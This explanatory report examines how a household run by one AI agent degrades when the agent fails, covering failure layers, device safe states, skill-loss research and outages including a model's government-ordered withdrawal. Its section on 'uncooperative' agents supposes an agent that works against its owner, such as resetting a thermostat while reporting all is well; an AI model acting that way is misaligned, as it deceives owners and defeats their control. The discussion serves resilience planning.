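# Graceful degradation when a single AI agent runs a person's home, car and work

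## What one agent runs, and what is lost when it stops

A personal AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that acts for a person through connected devices and accounts. Earlier voice assistants mostly carried out one spoken command at a time. An agent can keep a task open for weeks, work on it while its owner (the person whose home, car and accounts it runs) is asleep, and use the owner's logins to finish it. The provider, the company that supplies the agent or the model behind it, usually runs it on distant servers.

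By late 2026 several large companies offered such agents to the public, and makers of lights, appliances and cars were opening their products to them. Each new connection saves the owner some work but adds something that stops when the agent does. Engineers who design systems to survive a broken part aim for graceful degradation, which means the system loses its functions in a planned order so that the essential ones continue. In a household with this kind of design, a person who lost the agent on a winter night would still be able to open the front door and keep the house warm.

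### What personal agents could control in late 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched Dots on September 29, 2026. A Dot is an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and browser, and at launch it could connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). A Dot on a personal account at first cost at least $100 a month. OpenAI began adding Dots to its $20 plan on December 2 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

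The everyday examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are mostly errands, such as noticing a higher internet bill and looking for a better deal. A Dot has broad access for running them. According to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026), it can work in email and calendar accounts from Google, Microsoft and Apple, fill in logins from a password manager and, in the US, check out at online shops. The owner approves every purchase and can set rules for when the Dot must ask first. Only the owner can change a password.

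Meta released its own agent, Muse, three weeks before Dots, starting with phone users in the US. According to Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026), Muse makes a plan for a request and carries it out once the owner authorizes it, while a second agent, Sentinel, checks that Muse does nothing online without approval. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse can order groceries and call customer service lines. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, the reviewer let it find a missed message in an inbox, help write the reply and send it.

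Google's Gemini has the widest reach across phone, home and car. Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists commands that lock all the doors, and a single request that dims the lights, sets the temperature and turns on the television. *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* (Agnihotri, 2026) announced that Gemini can turn up the heat, switch on the defroster and report the battery level in cars that run Google's dashboard software. Gemini came to Apple's dashboard system in November, with spoken inbox summaries and daily briefings (Daryanani, 2026, *Talk it through with Gemini, now on Apple CarPlay*). That month it also became able to phone businesses and pay with Google Pay for US users (Giret, 2026, *Google Gemini Can Now Call Businesses and Complete Purchases on Users' Behalf*). Amazon's Alexa+, the language-model successor to its Alexa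 voice assistant, does many of the same things inside the home.

A more technical owner can assemble something similar. Bhutani (2026), in *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, had Anthropic's model Claude audit devices and build scripts by connecting it to Home Assistant, an open-source automation program that runs on a server in the house. The connection used the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that lets models use outside tools, and open-source agents can connect the same way. Device makers have begun to adopt the protocol too. The lighting company Nanoleaf used it to let ChatGPT and Claude control its lights, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Nanoleaf will soon let you control your smart lights*.

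None of these products runs a person's whole life. Dots and Muse are strongest at handling accounts, such as mail, shopping and files. Gemini does more with physical devices, but in April Google was still promising drivers access to their Google Home devices "in the near future", and it offers parts of Gemini for Home only as early access. Google also warns drivers against relying on Gemini for critical information or safety-related matters. Samsung appears to be preparing to let outside agents control devices through its SmartThings app, based on unreleased features that Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Samsung is testing agentic SmartThings features to run smarter automations*, found in November. A single agent that runs the home, car, accounts and job is therefore an extrapolation, but a short one, since most of the pieces are on sale and an owner can already connect many of them to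 one agent.

### An example household

The household here is invented, and its agent does somewhat more than any single product on sale. Two adults share a house. One, the owner, set up the agent under a personal account. The other sleeps with a bedside breathing machine and can talk to the agent through a kitchen speaker, but has no login to the account.

| Part of the household | What the agent does with it |
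|---|---|
| Front-door lock | Locks it at night and opens it for expected visitors |
| Heat pump | Sets temperatures and heating hours |
| Water valve | Closes the main supply when a sensor reports a leak |
| Smoke alarms | Forwards alarms to both phones; the alarms sense smoke and sound by themselves |
| Bedside breathing machine | Reads the nightly data and orders supplies; the machine controls its own airflow |
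| Electric car with a phone key | Schedules charging and cabin heat; the phone unlocks and starts the car |
| Shared email and calendar | Sorts mail, answers routine messages, books appointments |
| Bill payments | Pays recurring bills and flags unusual ones |
| Password manager | Fills in logins for nearly everything above |
| Employer account | Handles the owner's work mail, files and meetings |

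### One command, eight layers

At ten in the evening the owner says, "Lock up and warm the car at seven." The agent software, which consists of the app on the phone or speaker and the agent's stored memory, rules and schedules, sends the request to the model with a list of the devices it may use. The model then has to interpret the request. If "at seven" applied to both tasks, the front door would stay unlocked all night, so a sensible reading is to lock the door now and warm the car in the morning.

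The model does this work on the provider's servers. To act on the result, the agent needs two stored permissions, one for the owner's account with the lock maker and one for the account with the carmaker. Each company's cloud checks the permission and forwards the instruction. The lock receives its instruction through the home network and turns its bolt. The car has its own mobile connection, so its instruction can arrive without going through the home network.

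| Layer that fails | What stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (phone lost, or nobody awake to approve) | New requests and approvals | Tasks the owner approved earlier |
| Agent software | Memory, rules and any schedule the agent keeps | The device makers' own apps |
| Model | Interpreting requests and choosing actions | Fixed schedules that need no model |
| Provider's servers | Everything the agent does, in every part of the household | The makers' apps and the controls on the devices |
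| Account login | Every action behind that login, though the agent may still answer | Other accounts; devices by hand |
| Device maker's cloud | Remote control of that maker's devices | Other makers' devices; keypads and buttons |
| Home network | Remote control of the lock, heat pump and valve | The car, and the agent on a phone with mobile data |
| Device | That one function | The rest of the household |

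The damage from a failure depends on how many functions share the failed layer. A dead lock motor affects only one door. The agent software, the model and the provider's servers handle both halves of the command, as well as the bills, the calendar and the job, so a failure in any of these three layers stops all those functions at once. A login failure does the same if the owner uses one account to sign in everywhere.

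Layers can also fail partially. According to Thesis9, a Dot that has used up its daily allowance can still chat but cannot start new tasks in other threads until the limit resets, so it will seem to be working if its owner tests it by saying hello. Deleting a Dot loses its context, and a replacement starts without it. Outside services can also refuse the agent. ABC News reported that Amazon denied Muse access to its website in September, telling users that "unauthorized AI" broke its terms. Muse was running and its users had valid Amazon accounts.

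Cars have a better arrangement, because the ability to drive doesn't depend on the systems most likely to fail. Gemini in a car with Google's software requires the driver to sign in to a Google account. Google tells owners that when the car is offline or signed out, they lose some apps and features but can still drive.

The seven o'clock half of the command depends just as much on where the schedule is stored. If the agent keeps it on the provider's servers and sends the instruction in the morning, an outage at seven leaves the car cold. If the agent sets the car's own timer at ten in the evening, the heater still starts even when every layer above the car fails overnight. Scripts that an agent writes for a home server such as Bhutani's can likewise run without the model once the server stores them. Two agents that look identical to their owners on an ordinary day can therefore differ greatly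 in how much keeps working when they stop.

### The condition each device settles into

A single point of failure is one component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. The provider's servers are a single point of failure for the evening command. The solution is a fallback mode, the reduced way a function works when the agent is not running it. For example, the owner can turn a key in the door or start the car's heater from the carmaker's app. Fallback modes make graceful degradation possible, but somebody still has to decide which functions to give up first. The example household can start with bargain hunting and meeting notes, then give up a warm car soon after. It should never lose smoke detection, the breathing machine or a way out of the house.

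Each device also needs a safe state, the condition it should settle into when nothing is controlling it.

A fail-safe device stops in a harmless condition. For example, a water valve with a return spring closes when the power fails, and the worst result is a dry tap. Many motorized valves have no such spring and stay where they were, so a valve left open won't stop water from flowing to a burst pipe.

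A fail-secure device stays locked when it loses power. The household's front-door lock stays locked if its batteries die while the bolt is out, but people inside can still leave by turning the handle. The term "fail-safe" can mislead newcomers, because locksmiths use it for a lock that opens when it loses power. The danger they have in mind is a person trapped in a fire.

A fail-operational device keeps working when something fails. A mains-powered smoke alarm with a backup battery, for example, keeps sensing smoke during a power cut until the battery runs down. This is the most expensive of these designs because it needs a backup for whatever fails, and it makes sense where stopping is itself dangerous.

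No device has a single state that is safe in all conditions. A heat pump that switches itself off is harmless in May but can leave a house with frozen pipes in January. Built-in protections mostly respond to a loss of power or an internal fault, whereas a device that loses its agent still has power and may keep following its last instruction. If the agent lowers the heating to 12°C while the household is on holiday and then goes down before they return, the heat pump will hold the house at 12°C. Its built-in protections won't start because the pump itself has no fault.

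### Unavailable and uncooperative agents

An agent is unavailable when it does nothing, whether because the servers are down, the login has expired or the owner's plan no longer includes it. An agent is uncooperative when it is running but refuses, ignores or works against its owner's instructions. The cause can be anything from a provider's safety rule to an attacker's interference.

The mildest loss can come from an ordinary product change. In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, a post on a smart-lock maker's forum, Joe described an Android Auto shortcut that used to ask for a PIN and then open the front door as the car pulled into the driveway. After the switch to Gemini, Joe wrote, the assistant no longer supported actions that need a PIN. This is one user's account, and Google most likely restricted these actions deliberately. Even so, a person outside the locked door could not use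 the assistant to open it, although the assistant was otherwise working.

When an agent is unavailable, the owner can turn the thermostat up by hand and the setting stays. An uncooperative agent still has its permissions, so it can turn the thermostat back down while reporting that all is well. Any fallback that starts by asking the agent to hand over control depends on cooperation that has already failed. Even the provider's off switch may not stop everything. Thesis9 reported that pausing a Dot can leave separate or scheduled tasks running unless the owner stops those too.

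The second kind of failure therefore needs a fallback that does not involve the agent. Part of it is physical, such as a metal key or a thermostat on the wall. The owner also needs to be able to revoke the permissions and credentials through which the agent acts, using the lock maker's or carmaker's own account page. This is harder in the example household because the agent fills in the passwords for those pages and sorts the inbox where the reset links arrive. An owner who has forgotten how to log in without the agent would have to go through it to remove it. A master password on paper and a recovery address the agent cannot read prevent this problem if the owner sets them up beforehand.

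## How people come to depend on the agent

Dependence on the agent mostly builds up as a side effect of the agent working well. For example, an owner may forget the password to their account with the lock maker without ever having decided to rely on the agent for it. Four processes produce this dependence, and all four could be well advanced in the example household after a year or two.

### How dependence builds up in the example household

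People lose skills they stop using. Before the agent, the owner knew how to program the heat pump and roughly how long the house took to warm up. After two winters of leaving the heating to the agent, the owner may remember that the wall control has a frost setting but not how to reach it.

As the agent changes heating hours, creates door codes and answers messages, its memory often becomes the only record of what it did. That record includes promises to other people. Suppose the agent has arranged for a plumber to come on Thursday and plans to open the door at nine. If it goes down on Wednesday night, the plumber will be left outside, and the owner won't know about the visit without searching the sent mail.

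Manual alternatives to the agent become harder to use. The front door still takes a metal key, but neither adult in the household has carried one since the agent began opening the door, and the only copy hangs inside, in the hallway. Someone has taped over a wall switch because visitors turn it off, which takes the smart bulb offline. The electricity company no longer posts paper bills, so nobody has an account number to read out over the phone.

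Leaving also gets harder. A household that switched to another company's agent would start without the old one's memory, just as it would after deleting a Dot. Even if the provider lets the owner export the agent's memory as text, the text contains preferences and facts, not permissions. The owner would still have to reconnect every account and rebuild every schedule the old agent kept. Only automations stored on a home server or in the devices themselves would carry over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is about whole societies, but its test also applies to a household. It asks whether people can reverse the delegation in practice, regardless of any formal right to withdraw. An owner can cancel the agent's subscription at any time, but the house might not run properly the following week.

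### Bainbridge's argument about automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why automation makes people worse at taking over from it. The short paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began by noting that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the human operator. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

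Taking over an automated plant requires manual skill to steady it and knowledge to find the fault. Both come from practice, which the automation has removed. An operator who once moved the plant smoothly to a new setting may now overshoot, and then can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy control. People also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

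Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once doesn't have that understanding. Similarly, an owner who wakes up in a cold house has to work out whether the agent lowered the heating for a holiday, the electricity price went up or the heat pump broke.

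Watching the automation closely doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. After the first few weeks, people would probably read a household agent's daily summary without taking it in.

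Bainbridge warned against "graceful degradation" in computers, by which she meant performance that worsens gradually. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a control system that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Giving up functions in a planned order is compatible with this advice only if the household learns of each loss when it happens.

Her last irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator.

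A house is much easier to run than a chemical plant, and turning up a thermostat doesn't require fine timing, so her point about hand skills applies only weakly to homes. Her point about knowledge applies much better, and later research on pilots supports treating hand skills and knowledge separately.

### Skill loss in pilots and doctors

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they had. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic flying aids off, yet the group's control of the aircraft was mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks. Without the flight computer, they made more mistakes tracking their position and choosing the next navigational step, and they had trouble recognising failed instruments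 after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings. Performance on these tasks was linked to how often a pilot's mind wandered while the automation was flying.

Manual skills can also fade without recent practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. The study compared groups of pilots rather than following individuals over time, but it suggests that an owner who ran a house by hand for twenty years shouldn't rely on that experience.

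The closest evidence for household procedures is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills that involve some physical movement. Without use, people lost half of their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months. By these averages, someone who learned the heat pump's controls in March would have lost half of the gain in accuracy by late September, just before needing them again. The rate probably varies with the type and complexity of the task, and closing a tap is simpler than many of the tasks studied. But most owners never trained on these household tasks at all.

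Evidence on AI specifically is more mixed. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors used the software on some days but not others. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months after. The comparison covered 1,443 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

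Other changes could explain part of that drop. The number of examinations nearly doubled between the two periods, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. The detection rate with the software switched on was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed.

A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had the software, but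 after adjustment for differences between patients, they ended about where they had started. Three of these seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, so the result for the less experienced group is less certain. This trial is stronger than the Polish study because the researchers planned it in advance and measured detection after removing the software, though the two studies measured detection differently.

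In both countries the doctors still held the instrument and searched for growths themselves. A household agent takes over the whole task, so its owner gets far less practice than the doctors did.

### Experiments that take the AI away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) came closer to simulating an outage in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, they gave some participants a chatbot that could supply the answers, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the final fraction problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who never had it.

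That comparison had a flaw, because the chatbot could have helped weaker participants pass the researchers' entry requirement. A second experiment fixed this and found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%, with no significant difference in skipping. A gap also appeared in reading comprehension, at 76% against 89%. In the second experiment, people who had asked for direct answers did worst, while people who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. However, participants chose how to use the chatbot, so that choice may not have caused the difference.

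These experiments show that people who have just had instant answers may try less hard without them, at least when giving up has no serious consequences. People would probably persist for longer in a freezing house. The experiments can't show that anyone lost a long-held skill, because the participants used AI for only 10 to 15 minutes and the researchers tested them immediately afterwards.

Longer studies have conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which access to a chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later unaided exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable harm. In another experiment, with 120 students, those who had studied with a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days. *When the Scaffold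 Stays On* (2026) describes a similar result among 52 software developers, in which those who had learned with AI later scored 17% lower without it.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite among 211 undergraduates. Students who could use AI while studying scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. Students who had the AI write their essays submitted better essays at first, but lost that advantage a week later when they wrote without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no sign of harm when participants later answered follow-up questions without AI, and less educated participants kept part of their gain.

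Differences in whether the person or the AI does the thinking may explain much of the disagreement. Fan considers this explanation strong but unproven, because no experiment has randomly assigned who does the thinking. If it is right, a household agent would be an unfavourable case, since its purpose is to do tasks so that the owner doesn't have to.

Fan also distinguishes people who already have a skill from people still learning it. Most of these experiments tested people who were still learning, so they apply more to someone who moves into an automated house than to the owner who set it up.

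*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a diary study of ten heavy users in South Korea who were asked to work without language models for four days. Participants postponed tasks, gave some up and misjudged how long the work would take. Several avoided asking colleagues for help because they felt it would burden them, although two who did ask found people more helpful than the AI. One said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week. All ten knew when they would get their tools back, but the owner in the example household would not, and might not know which work commitments the agent had made.

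None of these AI studies tested a household task. Together with the research on pilots, they suggest that the owner will still be able to turn a tap or a key, but may have forgotten which tap to turn, what to do next and what the agent last did.

### Which skills are worth keeping

People have given up many skills without harm, such as starting a car with a hand crank. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats delegation as harmless when the delegate is reliable and the lost skill matters only in limited situations. Much of what a household agent does fits that description, such as comparing broadband prices and scheduling dentist appointments.

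An agent can also document a home better than its owner does. It can list every device with its model number, settings and battery date, as Claude could begin to do when Bhutani had it audit a Home Assistant setup. In many homes without an agent, one person keeps all this in their head, and the others don't realise how much until that person is in hospital. A household whose agent writes everything down could be less fragile, but only if people have a copy they can read when the agent is unavailable.

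The skills worth keeping are those someone may need before help arrives. Time to harm is how long a function can be unavailable before someone is hurt or a serious loss occurs. For each function, the household can identify who would have to act within that time. The times below are rough estimates for the example household.

| Event while the agent is down | Time to harm | Who may have to act | What they need to know |
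|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm sounds | Minutes | Anyone inside | The way out and how the front door opens |
| Pipe bursts | Minutes to hours | Anyone inside | Where the stop tap is and which way it turns |
| Breathing machine stops | Depends on the person; their clinic can advise | The user or a carer | How to restart it and whom to call |
| Heating stops in a hard frost | Hours | Anyone staying there | How to use the wall control |
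| Phone won't open the car | Usually hours | Either adult | Where the spare car key is |
| A regular bill goes unpaid | Days to weeks | The owner | Which bills exist and how to pay them |
| Nobody looks for cheaper broadband | None | Nobody | Nothing |

If a failure could cause harm within minutes, people need to know what to do by heart, which takes occasional practice. If harm is hours away, a clear sheet of instructions will usually do. A driver who has to take over from an automated car may have only seconds, which is too little time to read instructions.

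### People who never learned the system

When the agent fails, someone other than the owner often has to act. Suppose the agent is down while the owner is abroad and a carer is spending the night with the second adult. The carer doesn't know that the house has an agent and has never seen the stop tap. The owner could explain both but is asleep in another time zone.

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same problem can arise in a household whenever a guest or babysitter is home alone. Refresher practice can't help people who never had the skills, so the controls have to be obvious. A labelled stop tap and a thermostat with an ordinary dial will help them more than an excellent manual for the agent.

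The second adult in the home needs more access than a guest does, and can get it while everything still works. This includes a separate login for the lock and the heating, a metal key, and permission to speak to the agent's supplier without the owner present. The kitchen speaker isn't a backup, because it connects to the same agent.

### What to keep outside the agent

The household needs a short set of instructions on paper, kept where a visitor will notice them. The first page should cover the actions needed soonest to prevent harm, with photographs of the stop tap, the fuse box and the heating control. Bainbridge pointed out that written procedures can't cover every possibility and that operators have to fill the gaps, so the steps should have a simple sketch beside them of where water and electricity enter the house, to help people deal with a fault that nobody foresaw.

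The household should keep spare keys where it can reach them without the agent. A neighbour can keep one front-door key, since a key in the hallway doesn't help someone locked outside. The car's spare key belongs indoors, and both adults should know where it is. The household should also test each key in its lock before relying on it.

The contact list should give phone numbers for the emergency services, the clinic and the breathing machine's supplier, followed by the plumber, the heating installer, the lock maker, the bank and the neighbour with the key. It should also include account or customer numbers, because support staff may ask for them. Master passwords don't belong on a sheet that every visitor can read. They can go in a sealed envelope elsewhere, with copies of important financial and medical records.

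The list of automations takes the most work, and it is the part an owner is least likely to remember. For each one it should record where the instruction is stored and what happens if the agent disappears. In the example household, part of it might look like this:

| Automation | Where it is stored | If the agent disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the front door at eleven | Lock maker's app | Continues |
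| Warm the car on workdays | Agent's memory | Stops; set the timer in the car |
| Close the water valve after a leak alarm | Agent's memory | Stops; close the stop tap by hand |
| Hold the heating at 12°C during holidays | Heat pump, as the last instruction | Stays at 12°C until someone changes it |
| Order breathing-machine supplies each month | Agent's memory | Stops; phone the supplier |

Writing the list can also reveal automations that run in the wrong place. For example, closing the water valve during a leak shouldn't depend on a distant server, so the owner should move that automation to the valve's own controller if it has one.

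The agent can draft all of these papers, probably more thoroughly than the owner would. A person, preferably someone who didn't set up the system, still has to check them by walking through the house and following each step without the agent's help. The papers also go out of date whenever the agent changes a setting. The owner can print the date on every page and have the agent prepare a new copy each season with the changes marked. The old copy can stay on the wall until someone has checked the new one.

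## Why an agent stops working, and for how long

One evening the second adult in the example household talks to the kitchen speaker and gets no answer. The router may have lost its connection, the owner's payment card may have expired, or the provider's servers may be down. Anyone in the house can restart the router. Only the owner can update the card, and nobody there can repair the servers.

How long a loss lasts depends mostly on who has to end it. Engineers usually repair broken servers within hours, but when a company or government has decided to switch a service off, the loss can last for weeks or be permanent.

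### Failures at home and in the owner's account

Most local failures are short, and the household can fix many of them at the fuse box or the router, but it cannot fix a wider power cut. On April 28, 2025, most of Spain and Portugal lost power around midday, and many homes were still without it that night. Mobile networks also failed as the batteries at phone masts ran down, so people could not rely on their phones to reach an agent whose servers were running normally elsewhere. Metal keys and gas rings still worked, and everyone knew at once that something was wrong.

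A failed payment is easy to fix once the owner notices it. The warning usually goes to an email inbox that the agent sorts, so the owner should also have the bank send card alerts to a phone.

A suspended account is harder to recover from, because the company that suspended it decides whether to restore it. In May 2023 Amazon locked an American customer, Brandon Jackson, out of his account for about a week after a delivery driver reported hearing a racist remark from Jackson's doorbell. Jackson wrote that nobody had been home and that the doorbell had played an automatic greeting. He learned of the lockout when he found his Amazon Echo smart speaker signed out. His lights kept working because he could control them through Apple's Siri and his own equipment.

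Some suspensions are permanent. In 2021 Google closed the account of a father whose phone had uploaded medical photos of his young son, and did not reopen it after the police found no crime. He also lost his email and phone number. An owner who uses one account for the agent, email and phone could lose all three in the same way.

### Outages at the provider

The Google Home outage of August 2026 was a failure on the provider's side. It began late on August 17 and lasted for most of 12 hours for some users, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google Home devices should now be up and running again*. Many speakers and displays did not respond to voice commands and gave no error. The lights and thermostats they controlled still worked, and Schenck could control devices by hand from the phone app.

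Because the speakers gave no explanation, owners blamed their own equipment. Android Central's *Google Home outage left Nest devices stuck and unresponsive* describes people restarting routers and factory-resetting devices, often with no effect. Some displays were still stuck on a loading screen after the reset. Scheduled routines also failed. One of the site's editors asked for the television to be turned off, got an error, tried again a minute later and waited about 30 seconds. People mostly learned the cause from each other on Reddit, where Google later confirmed the fix.

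A household whose speaker stops working should check whether other people have the same problem before resetting anything. A reset cannot fix a server fault, and it can erase settings that the owner will have to rebuild.

An outage can also break the link between two services while both still have power and an internet connection. Younker (2026) reported in *Amazon Alexa was down* that Amazon's Alexa stopped connecting with Ring, Amazon's own brand of doorbells and alarms, on July 23, 2026. Buying everything from one maker therefore does not protect against this kind of fault.

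Faults in the model itself tend to be partial. On July 16, 2026, some requests to one of the models in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that offers models from several companies, failed over a period of four and a half hours. The failure rate averaged 1.4% and peaked at 30.85%, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). Users could avoid the fault by switching to another model. Switching was harder on September 3, when a fault at Anthropic hit several Claude models at once for almost three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

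### When several services fail together

An account with a second provider can cover an outage at the first, unless the outage starts at a company both depend on. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one event that disables both a component and its backup.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents computers to thousands of other companies. On October 20, 2025, a fault in the address system for one of its databases spread through its largest American region, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Alexa and Ring failed, along with banking apps, games and messaging services that had no visible connection to Amazon. Some Eight Sleep beds, which heat and cool the sleeper through a cloud service, got stuck at the wrong temperature or in a raised position. Within days the company added a mode that lets a phone control the bed over Bluetooth when the cloud is unreachable, which the hardware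 could evidently have supported from the start.

A month later Claude's website failed for about three hours because of a third-party vendor, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025). Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had a large outage the same day, and ChatGPT went down with it, so an owner who kept ChatGPT as a backup for Claude would have lost access to both.

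Providers can also fail on the same day without any known common cause. Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had incidents on September 3, 2026, and that Google's Gemini was the only one of the four big services without an official notice.

In November 2026 the trouble spread well beyond AI. Within about a week, banks and email services failed, malware disrupted hundreds of websites, and a nationwide stop grounded flights in the US. Wilkins (2026), in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*, noted that people in Washington were still arguing over whether the failures had anything in common. Grant and Hoffman-Andrews (2026), of the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also listed Apple devices in *Outage Chaos*, where their colleague Mir (2026) blamed over-reliance on a few cloud companies. Whatever the cause, a household's agent could have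 run perfectly all week and still have been unable to pay a bill or read the mail.

In the same period, people who used Apple's sign-in button in Claude's iPhone app could not log in for 66 hours, from November 13 until November 16, according to Anthropic's incident log (2026). Most of Anthropic's other services were working normally. A second login method, set up beforehand, would probably have let these people in.

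### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The longest loss of a leading AI model so far was not caused by a technical fault. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, which it had designed for long agent tasks with little supervision. The model became unavailable three days later.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 1 p.m. Eastern the next day, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected security teams. This account comes from a source close to Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models stayed up, and a formal order followed.

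The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including those in the US and those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone. It disputed the grounds for the order, arguing that the flaws the researchers had found were minor and that other public models could find them too.

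Users had little warning. Anthropic posted a notice on its status page at 8:50 p.m., and IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists its severity as "minor". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was running a script that sent the model a greeting every minute. His published log (Willison, 2026) shows a friendly reply at 9:57 p.m. and, at 9:59, an error message suggesting an older model, Opus 4.8.

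The effect depended on how each product chose its model. In Claude's own apps, new conversations moved to Opus 4.8 or the user's default model, while open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reported that software that specified Fable 5 by name got errors until somebody changed it. Developers found automated work stopped halfway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

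Customers who bought Fable 5 through another company also lost access. AWS cut it off in every region at Anthropic's request, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), and GitHub removed it from all versions of Copilot (GitHub, 2026). Both companies kept the other Claude models, so most users could switch to one within minutes if their software allowed it.

Some people who switched from Fable 5 to another model got worse results. A ServeTheHome writer's programming workflow stopped because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it. Opus 4.8 also had 42 minutes of raised error rates on June 17, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). On June 15, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 under an earlier plan. Requests to them failed with no automatic replacement, as Claude Marketplaces (2026) warned that day. Anyone who had kept one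 of these models as a backup for Fable 5 lost both Fable 5 and the backup within three days.

Nobody could say how long the withdrawal would last. A White House adviser wrote in the first days that officials wanted the model back "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). On the fifteenth day, Axios reported that a return was close but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to agree. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1, after just over 18 days. Customers of other cloud companies waited longer.

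Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter and different pricing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. When the filter blocks a request, the software notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic first planned to limit Fable 5 to pay-per-use customers from July 8 (Android Authority, 2026), but then included it in its more expensive plans from July 20, while subscribers on cheaper plans had to buy credits (Willison, 2026). An owner on a cheap plan could therefore have regained the model on July 1 and lost included access later that month.

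Some agents did not switch back automatically. Cosmic, which sells software for managing websites, had moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8 during the withdrawal. The agents stayed on that model until someone changed the setting, according to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*.

One case is little basis for predicting how long the next order would last, and the law doesn't help much. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws and other governance instruments for AI. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully specified when a stopped system may start again.

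### Retired models and discontinued products

Companies often retire models, but they usually announce it first. On March 31, 2026, GitHub (2026) told Copilot users that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4 on May 6, and it recommended Sonnet 4.6 instead. On July 31, GitHub (2026) announced that it would retire Sonnet 4.6 on September 1, except for individual subscribers on annual plans. Most people who took the advice in May had to switch again less than four months later.

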